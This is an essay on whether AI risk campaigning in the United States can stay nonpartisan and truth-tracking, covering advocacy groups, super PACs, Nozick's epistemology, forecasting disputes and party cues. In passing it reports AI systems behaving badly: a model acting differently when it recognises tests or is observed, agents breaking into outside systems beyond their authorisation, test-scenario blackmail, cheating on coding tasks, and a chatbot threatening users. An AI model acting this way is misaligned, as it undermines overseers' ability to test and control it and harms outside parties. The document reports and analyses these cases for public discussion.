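# Partisanship and truth in public campaigning about AI risk

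## What AI risk advocacy is, and what partisan and truth-tracking mean

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes very large harm, up to the loss of human control over AI systems or human extinction. AI risk advocacy is public campaigning, lobbying and electoral spending meant to make governments act on that risk. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in the AI newsletter Transformer, says that people concerned about AI risk spent years talking mostly to one another, to company executives and to the policymakers they could reach, partly because they feared that public attention would start a race to build the systems that worried them. By 2026 they were holding protests, promoting bills and paying for election advertising in the United States, where the two main parties turn many issues into partisan contests. Many campaigners would rather persuade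 people with evidence than have AI risk become another of those contests.

The older label, "AI safety", has become too loose to be of much use. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* found in 2024 that people were using it to mean the fear of extinction, worries about racial and gender bias in algorithms and, in Elon Musk's circle, the removal of speech filters they considered "woke". Job loss, deepfakes and chatbots that harm children are more immediate harms that matter in their own right, but a law that deals with them may do nothing about loss of control.

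### What campaigners claim and what they ask for

In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez argues that governments have to step in because no company wants to slow down first. A company that did would lose customers and its best researchers to rivals. Companies are racing to build systems more powerful than today's, she says, and AI already helps to build its own successors, so the pace may quicken. The two main ways of checking a model, watching its behaviour in tests and reading its written reasoning, are becoming less reliable. She reports that OpenAI's model Astra recognised tests as tests about half the time, and wrote out much less of its reasoning when told it was being observed.

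Campaigners vary widely in the strength of their claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote in 2023 that if somebody builds a too-powerful AI under present conditions, he expects every human to die shortly afterwards. An Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 posted that his colleagues believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* credits that post with setting off loud Democratic demands for regulation. Expecting everyone to die is a stronger claim than saying it could happen, and evidence that supports the weaker claim may not support the stronger one.

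Campaigners' demands range from disclosure rules to a worldwide halt in AI development. New York's RAISE Act requires laboratories that build the most advanced models to publish information about their safety protocols and disclose breaches. Campaigners also want mandatory testing before release and audits, in which outsiders check a company's claims about itself. The companies have at least discussed auditing one another, a subject the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* covered in September 2026. Another demand is liability, which would let injured people recover damages. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026) reports that the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would class AI systems as products. Protesters in San Francisco asked company heads to promise to pause development if everyone else does, and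 some groups want a treaty that would bind governments. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred can readily support audits, but would need much more conviction or caution to support a treaty halting development.

Opposition to data centres is a separate cause from AI risk advocacy, although some people support both. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* points out that local campaigns against data centres have focused mainly on noise, electricity bills and the environment, and that blocking construction would do little to prevent catastrophe. Developers would build in other states, or in other countries if there were a national ban, and engineers can improve models through better algorithms without more computing power. The Center for AI Safety wants strong AI regulation, so this argument cannot be attributed to industry self-interest.

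### Who campaigns, and who opposes them

Research institutes supply much of the evidence. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, testified to the Senate in September 2026 about incidents involving AI agents. Palisade Research co-wrote a forensic report on how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* lists both documents among its sources. Research and campaigning sometimes overlap. Nate Soares, president of the research institute MIRI, has toured with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and spoken at a street protest.

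Protest groups try to make the demand visible. Shapira, a member of PauseAI US, describes it in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* as a grassroots organisation "dedicated to an international treaty to pause frontier AI development until it’s safe". Its British counterpart called a March Against AI Extinction in London for 21 November 2026. The crowds have been modest. Transformer estimated that the San Francisco protest drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

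Lobbying groups work on the text of laws. Encode worked on the RAISE Act and on California's SB 53, a transparency law for advanced AI. It also fights preemption, where a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. Humans First, another advocacy group, employs Alex McCoy as an organiser to build support on the left.

AI companies are on several sides of the AI risk debate at once. Anthropic builds frontier models and has called for more regulation of them. Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, considers this combination a sham and says nobody serious about safety can work at Anthropic. Company staff also have their own opinions. According to Shapira in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*, more than 1,300 employees of frontier laboratories signed an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

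Election funds also campaign on AI policy. Many are super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, founded Public First Action to support candidates who favor oversight of AI, and Anthropic gave it $40 million in 2026. Its main opponent, the Leading the Future network, wants light federal rules. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz are among the network's largest donors, though Brockman later backed out of a second donation of $25 million. In one advertisement, the network warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", WYSU (2026) reported. Meta and Google fund other super PACs.

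Neither of the two big networks belongs to a party. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future runs one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. The researcher Molly White told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026) that the antagonism between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, both networks promote AI unabashedly and are funded largely by tech money. Public First thus sides with the protest groups on some bills but disagrees sharply with them about whether anyone should be building these systems.

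Some critics of the campaigners have no money in AI. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes a national ban on data centres on the grounds that it would harm innovation and bring the federal government into local land use.

The campaigners also disagree about how public to be. McCoy thinks Congress will write AI law to suit whichever organised groups take part, so people who worry about extinction should ally with those who worry about jobs, surveillance and children. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a badly run popular movement would stop campaigning about extinction and waste both experts' credibility and the public's vague sympathy for regulation. Neither position calls for joining a political party, although "going political" can sound as if it does.

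### When an issue is partisan

An issue is partisan when a person's party predicts their position on it and party leaders take opposed sides. Gun law in the United States meets both conditions. Democratic leaders campaign for stricter rules and Republican leaders campaign against them, and how a person votes is a fair guide to their view.

An issue is political if governments have to settle it, even if opinion on it doesn't divide by party. Federal preemption of state AI laws was a political issue in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws from a budget bill. Senators may have had very different reasons for their votes, but party did not predict how they voted.

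An issue is controversial if people disagree about it, whatever line they divide along. Computer scientists disagree about whether anyone needs to worry yet about machines smarter than humans. Yann LeCun, then a Meta executive, wrote in 2024 that the field should first have some hint of a design for "a system smarter than a house cat". His dispute with Yudkowsky is bitter, but it isn't between Democrats and Republicans.

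Salience is how much attention voters and politicians give an issue, whatever their view of it. The cost of living is highly salient. Joel Thayer of the Digital Progress Institute, a Washington policy group, said before the 2026 midterms that petrol and grocery prices would matter more to most voters than AI policy. Salience can rise by accident. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* observed that industry-backed groups had made AI more visible to voters by raising hundreds of millions of dollars to influence the debate.

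A dispute over AI can be political, controversial and salient without being partisan. In June 2026, Think Big and an affiliate of Public First Action spent millions of dollars against each other in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan over Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. The fight was salient in that district for a few weeks, but the candidates were all Democrats, so no one could tell from a candidate's party which side the candidate was on.

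Polarisation is the growth of distance between the parties. Elite polarisation happens among politicians and mass polarisation among voters, and either can grow faster than the other. Weigel's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (November 2025) described a president who was trying to stop state regulation of AI and a public whose worries were "without an anchor in one party". Politicians can also move apart without much conviction. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) attributes recent shifts more to political dynamics than to ideology, and gives the example of congressional Democrats who worked out their position on AI in government by responding to the Trump administration's use of it. After the 2026 elections, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* described prominent Democrats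 promising to use their new majority against "AI billionaires". A party line is therefore forming on the AI industry but not yet on extinction, and the two issues could stay separate or merge.

Disagreement over policy is also different from dislike of the other party, which political scientists call affective polarisation. Two voters may want the same safety tests, but one may still reject a bill requiring them because the other party wrote it. Competing for seats gives legislators another reason to oppose the other party's bills. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, House Democrats signalled strong opposition to a federal AI bill known as GAAIA and were reluctant to hand Republicans a win before the midterms, a reluctance that better evidence about AI risk would not remove.

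### Truth-tracking

A campaign can avoid siding with either party and still mislead people, so it also needs a standard for truth. A speaker or campaign is truth-tracking when its claims would change if the facts were different. The idea comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who tried in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) to explain what separates knowledge from a lucky guess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives an example of such a guess, in which William flips a coin, feels sure for no particular reason that it will land tails, and turns out to be right without having known.

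In an abridged version of the book's argument, Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, proposes that a person S knows a proposition p when four conditions hold:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
4. If p were true, S would believe that p.

Nozick called the last two conditions "variation" and "adherence", according to *The Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology*. Both concern situations close to the actual one. A driver who sees a real barn in a district full of papier-mâché fakes fails the variation condition, because he would have believed the same of a fake. Fakes in another country would not matter. For adherence, Nozick borrows a story in which newspapers correctly report that a dictator has been killed, and then every outlet in the country falsely denies it. One man misses the denials and still believes the original report. Nozick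 argues that this man does not know the dictator is dead, because he would have given up the belief if he had read the denials.

These conditions concern belief. To apply them to a campaign, we have to replace belief with assertion, so that the speaker would not assert the claim if it were false and would assert it if it were true. This change matters because a spokesman can form his beliefs carefully and still issue the same statement every week, whatever he believes. Since nobody can assert every truth, the adherence condition should cover only truths that bear on the campaign's subject, including unwelcome ones.

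A campaign can say only true things and still fail the variation condition. For example, a campaign might claim, correctly, that today's AI models are dangerous. It follows sixty safety tests a year and issues a press release only when a test raises an alarm. Each release is accurate. But if the models were harmless, and a harmless model set off a false alarm in 5 per cent of tests, the chance of at least one alarm in sixty independent tests would be 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95 per cent. The campaign would almost certainly still have had an alarm to publicise and made the same claim. A company that runs sixty tests and publishes only the clean ones to suggest that its models are safe also fails the condition.

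The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush restates Nozick's conditions as conditional probabilities, which lets us calculate how little the listener learns. A claim's value as evidence depends on how likely the campaign is to make it if it is true, divided by how likely the campaign is to make it if it is false. Here the ratio is at most 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, so a listener who thought the claim 50 per cent likely should now think it at most about 51 per cent likely. If the campaign had published the results of all sixty tests, the listener could have compared the number of alarms with the three that harmless models would produce on average.

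Nozick's account has been heavily criticized as a theory of knowledge. Barrington alone offers thirteen counterexamples. Most of them matter little here, because a definition of knowledge has to hold in every invented case, while a test for campaigns only has to pick out speakers whose message does not depend on the facts. But one objection also applies to the test. Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nozick, Robert (1938–2002)* (1998) notes that on Nozick's account a person can know "p and q" without knowing q. Take the sentence "AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and AI will kill everyone", and suppose that both halves are true. The smallest change that would make the sentence false is that the break-in never happened, and then no campaigner would have said it. The sentence therefore passes the test even if its author would have predicted extinction on any evidence. To avoid this, the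 test has to be applied to each claim separately. It is hardest to apply to the claims that matter most, because nobody can observe a world in which superintelligence turned out to be safe.

Campaigners who want to stay nonpartisan and track the truth therefore face three questions. Can evidence alone make the case for action when so much of that case concerns systems nobody has built? How does polarisation make it harder to pass laws and to keep them after a change of government? And how do individually accurate statements together give a false impression?

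## Can the evidence alone settle what to do about AI risk?

Campaigners who want to keep AI risk out of party politics often hope that good evidence will be enough. Their hope rests on an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Claims about AI risk are factual claims, which evidence can support or refute.
2. People who see the same evidence come to agree on the facts.
3. People who agree on the facts agree on policy.
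4. Therefore a campaign that keeps to the evidence need not become partisan.

Evidence can usually settle what to do about a cracked bridge girder because engineers can inspect the crack, most people will believe their report, and nobody wants the bridge to fall. All three conditions are harder to meet for AI risk.

### Tests and incidents

Whether AI will escape human control is a factual question, because it either will or won't, but nobody can look up the answer. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts this question with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation, but no such records exist for human extinction.

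Some of the evidence available in 2026 comes from controlled tests, in which researchers put a model in an invented situation and record what it does. Models have cheated on coding tasks, and one resorted to blackmail in a scenario that Anthropic devised. Such tests can show that a model is capable of a behaviour, but they give little idea of how often it would occur in ordinary use, where nobody is trying to provoke it. Good results are also hard to interpret, because a model that recognises a test, as OpenAI's Astra did about half the time, may behave better in it than elsewhere.

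The incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 are stronger evidence in one respect, because they affected real organisations that had not agreed to be involved. AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, went beyond what their developers had authorised and broke into outside computer systems, including Hugging Face's. These incidents show that AI systems can act against their developers' wishes outside fiction and the laboratory. But people were able to stop these agents, and extinction would require systems that nobody could stop. It is still unclear whether more capable models will be harder to correct, or whether developers learn enough from each failure to prevent a worse one.

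The public record of incidents also depends on what companies choose to publish. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft patched the faults but never published a report on the decisions that led to them. So outsiders can't tell how many failures go unreported, or how many uneventful runs there were for each failure. Counting the harm so far doesn't solve the problem. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal notes that a trend line through deaths from AI would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to today's technology.

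### Can anyone test the case for doom?

People could still have reason to trust an argument about future AI systems if it correctly predicted how present ones behave. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say the best-known argument that AI will cause human extinction does not do this. The three have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work their critics expect to destroy the world. They are responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present training methods will give AI systems preferences very different from human ones. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that once such systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

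Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes predictions about today's models, and accept that it would be unreasonable to demand a live example of a hostile superintelligence. They point out that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training data never contained, and hardly anyone catches a model plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares think friendly behaviour proves little, since training rewards a chatbot for sounding friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office could, by the same reasoning, be a poisoner. They also examine six lines of evidence for "alien" drives from the book's online appendix, including the blackmail, the cheating and a spell of antisemitism from the chatbot Grok, and find all of them recognisably human. They conclude that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory only explains results after the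 fact.

Part of the dispute is about an analogy with evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for having children, yet people invented contraception, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect trained AI systems to drift from their training goals in the same way. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, which holds very little of what a brain learns, whereas AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that developers adjust all those connections through a simple scoring rule that would easily fit into DNA, so their control is much less precise than it sounds.

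Calling the drives human is not very reassuring either. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a line-by-line reply, forum user S.K. points out that human drives did not stop ordinary Germans from supporting the Nazis. S.K. also notes that no existing model could live without people or seize power, so none has anything to gain by trying. Similarly, another reader on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that until systems are very capable, deception might not appear or might be trivial to correct.

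If S.K. is right, good behaviour by today's models neither refutes the theory of doom nor supports the opposite theory. Suppose that a dangerous line of models and a harmless one would both behave well while they are weak. Good behaviour is then about equally likely under either theory, so observing it should barely change a listener's view. If a confident forecast that all will be well rests only on how weak models behave, it is as hard to test as a confident forecast of doom.

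The two sides disagree about something people can observe before any disaster. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, as Microsoft can, while developers find and repair faults. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's models, which became more obedient from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that control methods must work on the first try once a system is strong enough to defeat humans. The incidents of 2026 look like the start of that middle period. Barnett and colleagues' view will gain some support if comparable incidents become rarer as models grow stronger, and lose some if the same faults return in more capable models. This test would fail if a model became good enough at hiding its faults.

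### Can a probability of extinction guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasts can't fill the gap that tests and incidents leave. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar events, as car insurers do, but nothing in the past resembles the creation of a superintelligent AI. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but they have no comparable model of how technology and governments will develop. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, which differs enormously from person to person.

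In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to human survival. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. A quarter of the experts said 12 per cent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 per cent or less. Among superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting other events, the median was 0.38 per cent. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another and could earn money by succeeding, yet the organisers reported that few changed their minds. The tournament took place long before the incidents of 2026, so the same people might give different figures now. Still, its result counts against the premise that people who see the same evidence come to agree.

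We also can't work out which forecaster to believe from a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster, F, who always reports the true probability of an event, and another, G, who also knows it but never reports less than ε, which is 1 per cent. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G misreports only one event in a hundred, and this lowers G's score very little even there. Under a common scoring rule, the logarithmic score, F's average lead is of the order of ε<sup>2</sup>, while random variation in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. If F and G answer different questions, F's lead therefore becomes clear after something like 1/ε<sup>4</sup> forecasts, or a hundred million. If they answered the same ones, much of the random variation would cancel and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough,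 but that is still far more than anyone could collect on rare disasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI is immensely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They accept that there are also reasons why forecasters might guess too low, but set these aside because, they argue, whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom must justify the numbers. This is a reasonable principle about the use of state power, but it is not evidence about AI.

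*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply from a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let the public track who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they endorse forecasts of milestones such as economic effects. They also say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. One of their readers raised a more damaging objection, that they can't be confident about this if nobody can estimate that risk. The reader is right. Not knowing a probability is no reason to think it is small, and a government that decides to wait is also relying on a guess.

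### How one report can push two people apart

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that two people with opposed opinions can see the same data, reason correctly, and both become more sure of what they already thought. This can happen when they disagree about how the data came about. The tournament's result is therefore not necessarily due to stubbornness.

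Suppose an AI company announces that its new model is too dangerous to release. Ann trusts the company and thinks it would be much more likely to say this if it were true. Ben thinks that AI companies use warnings as advertising, and that a company with a truly dangerous model would keep quiet to avoid regulation. With invented numbers, their reasoning looks like this:

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
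| Belief that the model is dangerous, before the announcement | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of the announcement if the model is dangerous | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of the announcement if it is not | 20% | 40% |
| Belief that the model is dangerous, after the announcement | 86% | 25% |

Both follow Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds of a claim by the ratio of the two chances in the middle rows. Ann's odds rise from 3 to 2 to 6 to 1, while Ben's fall from 2 to 3 to 1 to 3. The gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 61. It would grow even if Ben were less cynical and thought the announcement equally likely whether or not the claim was true, because he would stay at 40 per cent while Ann's estimate still rose.

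Such cases may not be rare. In an earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, Jern, Chang and Kemp found that this kind of divergence occurred fairly often in simulations of the models they considered. *Rational Irrationality* uses the same kind of model to study how beliefs about climate change diverge.

In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst says he thinks these models miss the central puzzle. He points out that a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule cannot expect their beliefs to drift in a particular direction. Ben's belief would have risen from 40 to 47 per cent if the company had made no announcement and fallen if it had made one, but the average of those two later beliefs, weighted by how likely he thought each one, is exactly 40. Real people can often predict which way their surroundings will push their opinions. Dorst argues that this drift can be rational too, but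 only under a different theory of rationality.

Another explanation is that people protect the beliefs of their own groups. *How political blinders hinder thought* describes a philosophy blog where readers voted to the top a comment that dismissed the question of how to give AI models good values as "tech bro talking points". An outsider would find it hard to tell justified distrust of AI companies from simple dislike. In either case, more announcements from the same companies won't get Ann and Ben to agree. A report from an organisation they both trust might, especially if each had said beforehand what result would change their mind.

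### From a probability to a policy

Now suppose that Ann and Ben do agree on the facts, and both put the chance of an AI disaster at 5 per cent. Call this chance p, the loss the disaster would cause L, and the cost of a policy that would prevent it C. Without the policy, the expected loss is p × L. The policy is worth its cost if p × L is greater than C, or in other words if

p > C/L.

Suppose Ann and Ben agree that a disaster has a 5 per cent chance of happening and that a policy would prevent it. Ann thinks the policy would cost 1 per cent as much as the disaster, so she supports it. Ben thinks it would cost 10 per cent as much, so he opposes it. Further tests of AI models would not settle their disagreement, which is about how the cost of the policy compares with the cost of the disaster.

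Some of their disagreement may still be factual, since economists can estimate how much growth a halt in AI development would prevent. But C and L also depend on value judgements, such as how much weight Ann and Ben give to people not yet born, to patients who might have lived if AI had helped to discover a drug, and to a programmer's freedom to publish a model. They may also disagree about how well the policy would work. If it removed only a tenth of the risk, the chance of disaster would have to be ten times higher to justify it. Ann's threshold would then rise to 10 per cent, and she would join Ben in opposing the policy.

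Narayanan and Kapoor note that some people treat L as almost unlimited, because extinction would prevent all the lives that might follow. As L grows without limit, C/L approaches zero, so any chance of extinction, however small, justifies any policy that would prevent it. They compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice. A campaigner who reasons this way would demand the same policy whatever the tests showed.

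The same formula shows where people with different estimates can still agree. The median estimate was 3 per cent among the tournament's AI experts and 0.38 per cent among its superforecasters. A policy with a threshold of 0.1 per cent is justified on both estimates, one with a threshold of 1 per cent only on the experts', and one with a threshold of 5 per cent on neither. *How political blinders hinder thought* says that the risk from advanced AI needn't be especially likely to be worth insuring against. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Nearly everyone could probably support making companies report serious incidents, because the burden is small. A worldwide halt is too burdensome for such broad agreement, so people who want one have to defend their values as well as their evidence.

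### When research makes a dispute worse

Scholars of environmental policy have struggled with this problem for longer. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), Daniel Sarewitz argued that more research can deepen a political conflict, because nature is complex enough that different sciences can give different, equally respectable accounts of it, and each side can choose the account that suits its values. In the dispute over genetically modified crops, for example, neither ecologists nor plant geneticists were doing bad science, but ecologists tended to look for unplanned effects on the environment, while plant geneticists were more confident that they could control the plants they had altered. Sarewitz recommends that people first argue openly about their values, then use research to pursue the goals they have settled on.

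People who want to restrict AI can cite researchers who search for a model's worst behaviour, while their opponents can cite the millions of ordinary conversations in which nothing goes wrong. More research of both kinds would give both sides more evidence to cite.

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke Jr. compares a group of people who learn that a tornado is approaching with a group debating abortion. The first group all want to survive, so information about the tornado's path largely settles what they should do. The second group want different things, and information cannot reconcile them. AI risk resembles both cases. Hardly anyone wants humanity to die out, but people disagree about how likely that is and what they would give up to prevent it.

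Pielke accepts that experts may campaign openly for a policy, but he objects when they claim to be reporting the science while promoting a political choice, which he calls stealth issue advocacy. An expert who says "the evidence shows that we must pause AI" is doing this, because the evidence can at most supply p, and the expert has added a value for C/L without mentioning it. A company that says the evidence doesn't justify regulation has done the same. It would be more honest to say "I put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent, and I would support a pause at anything above 1 per cent", because listeners could then accept one number and reject the other.

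### How much evidence should governments wait for?

Calls for better evidence can also serve a political purpose. When Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, vetoed the state AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said AI policy must rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued, also in 2024, that policies involving a heavy commitment should have to meet a high standard of evidence.

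Casper and colleagues quote all three and warn that such a standard can keep the evidence from ever appearing. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure. Dangers without precedent leave no record until it is too late, as when the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after nine successful missions. Companies also have reasons not to look closely, since lawyers advise them against writing down dangers that a court might later read about. The tobacco debate is a warning against this standard, because a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". Casper and colleagues add that five of the seventeen researchers in Bommasani's group had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Readers should have known about these ties, though they don't make the argument wrong.

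To solve this, Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. Process regulation governs how developers do their work, and is comparable to requiring nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly. They list fifteen aims, including registration of advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act is largely process regulation.

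Opponents of such rules may fear that heavier ones will follow. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. That is a good answer if lawmakers read the information fairly, but it is less reassuring to a company that expects its opponents to use its reports in their advertisements.

By 2025 the two groups had moved closer together. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) suggest that governments treat disagreement among experts as a prompt to generate more evidence. Beckwith's press summary, *Experts call for science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), quotes their view that "policy should accelerate evidence generation", which is close to what Casper and colleagues want. Stanford HAI's *Top scholars call for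 evidence-based approach to AI policy* adds that governments can help scientists form a consensus, but that this will be difficult because scientists are so divided on core issues.

Rules that require audits and incident reports can produce evidence, but a government must still decide what to do before it arrives. Such rules are most useful if dangerous systems develop slowly enough for lawmakers to read the results and respond. Campaigners who want a halt now doubt that there will be time. Waiting could be fatal if they are right, but a halt would lose years of benefits for nothing if they are wrong. People who fear waiting too long more than halting needlessly will ask for less evidence before they act.

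## How a factual question becomes a party question

Few voters will read a forensic report on an AI agent, so most will judge AI risk partly by what people they trust say about it. In the United States, many of those people belong to a party. Researchers have described four ways party comes to shape beliefs about facts. Parties may begin to compete over an issue that specialists had handled, voters may copy their leaders' views, people may defend what their group believes, and they may doubt a problem because they dislike the remedy.

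### From specialists to party competition

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that a small circle of officials, committee members and interest groups runs most policy most of the time. They treat their subject as technical and change the rules in small steps. A crisis, a new moral framing or a mass movement can bring in party leaders and the wider public, and policy may then change abruptly. Baumgartner and Jones traced such shifts by counting news articles and congressional hearings over several decades. The shifts don't always begin with a disaster. Press coverage of nuclear power turned hostile years before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

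American gun control went through a change of this kind. Before the 1980s, policymakers and experts discussed it mainly as crime prevention, and the National Rifle Association (NRA) gave much of its attention to hunting, conservation and marksmanship. At the NRA's 1977 convention in Cincinnati, members who wanted a more political organisation voted out the old leadership. The new leaders made the right to bear arms their main cause, and in 1980 the NRA endorsed a presidential candidate for the first time, the Republican Ronald Reagan. The 1972 Republican platform had promised to keep cheap handguns away from criminals, but the 1980 platform opposed federal registration of firearms. State laws later diverged too. Some states let people carry guns without a permit, while others passed red-flag laws, which let a court take guns from someone it considers dangerous.

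The convention probably mattered less than this story suggests. The political scientist Matthew Lacombe studied decades of editorials in the NRA's magazine and found that the organisation had encouraged gun owners to see themselves as a distinct group long before 1977. Conservative white Southerners were also leaving the Democratic Party in these years, which would have divided the parties on guns anyway. We can't tell from a single history how much each of these causes mattered. The leaders' quarrel also didn't divide voters on every question. People in both parties still widely support keeping guns from anyone under a domestic-violence restraining order.

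Public attention to an issue also doesn't determine how people will divide over it. AI was already in the news every day when senators from both parties united against the ban on state AI laws. The most likely cause of a party split is what party leaders tell their supporters.

### Following the leader

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that most people have no settled view on most policies. They pick up arguments from politicians and the press, reject those they recognise as coming from the other side, and answer pollsters with whatever comes to mind. If he is right, people who follow politics closely should agree when the two parties' leaders agree and divide most sharply when the leaders divide, because they know which side said what. More attention to an issue could then drive voters further apart.

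The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen ran the best-known experiments on such elite cues, published in *Party Over Policy* (2003). He gave students with strong political views an invented news report about a state welfare plan. The generous version paid a family with one child almost $800 a month, plus medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. The strict version paid $250 a month and ended for good after eighteen months. The students also learned from the report which party's members of Congress supported the plan.

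In the first experiment, with 48 liberals and 31 conservatives, the party's position outweighed the plan itself. Students rated their support from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour). Liberals averaged 5.46 when Democrats supported the plan and 3.15 when Democrats opposed it. Conservatives averaged 5.49 with Republican support and 2.69 without it. Two further experiments compared these reactions with what students thought when the report didn't mention a party:

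| Students and information | Generous plan | Strict plan |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, no party named | 4.75 | 3.31 |
| Liberals, told that Republicans backed the generous plan or Democrats the strict one | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Conservatives, no party named | 3.00 | 4.71 |
| Conservatives, told that Republicans backed the generous plan and Democrats the strict one | 5.00 | 3.57 |

Students who saw no party labels chose as their ideology would predict, but adding the labels reversed their preferences. In the third experiment, students who knew the parties' positions remembered as many details of the reports as those who did not, and said they had read them just as carefully. The students were largely unaware of the labels' effect. In the first experiment, they rated the details of the plan 5.71 out of 7 as a reason for their view, and the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican 3.25.

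In his fourth experiment, the one most relevant to factual disputes, Cohen traced the effect to a change in what students assumed the policy would do and which moral values they thought it involved. For instance, a Republican may assume that a job-training scheme teaches useful skills if told that Republicans support it, but that it gives money away if told that they oppose it. Cohen expected this to happen most with unfamiliar policies, because people already have firm ideas about issues like abortion. His reasoning would apply to AI audits, since few voters have firm ideas about what they involve.

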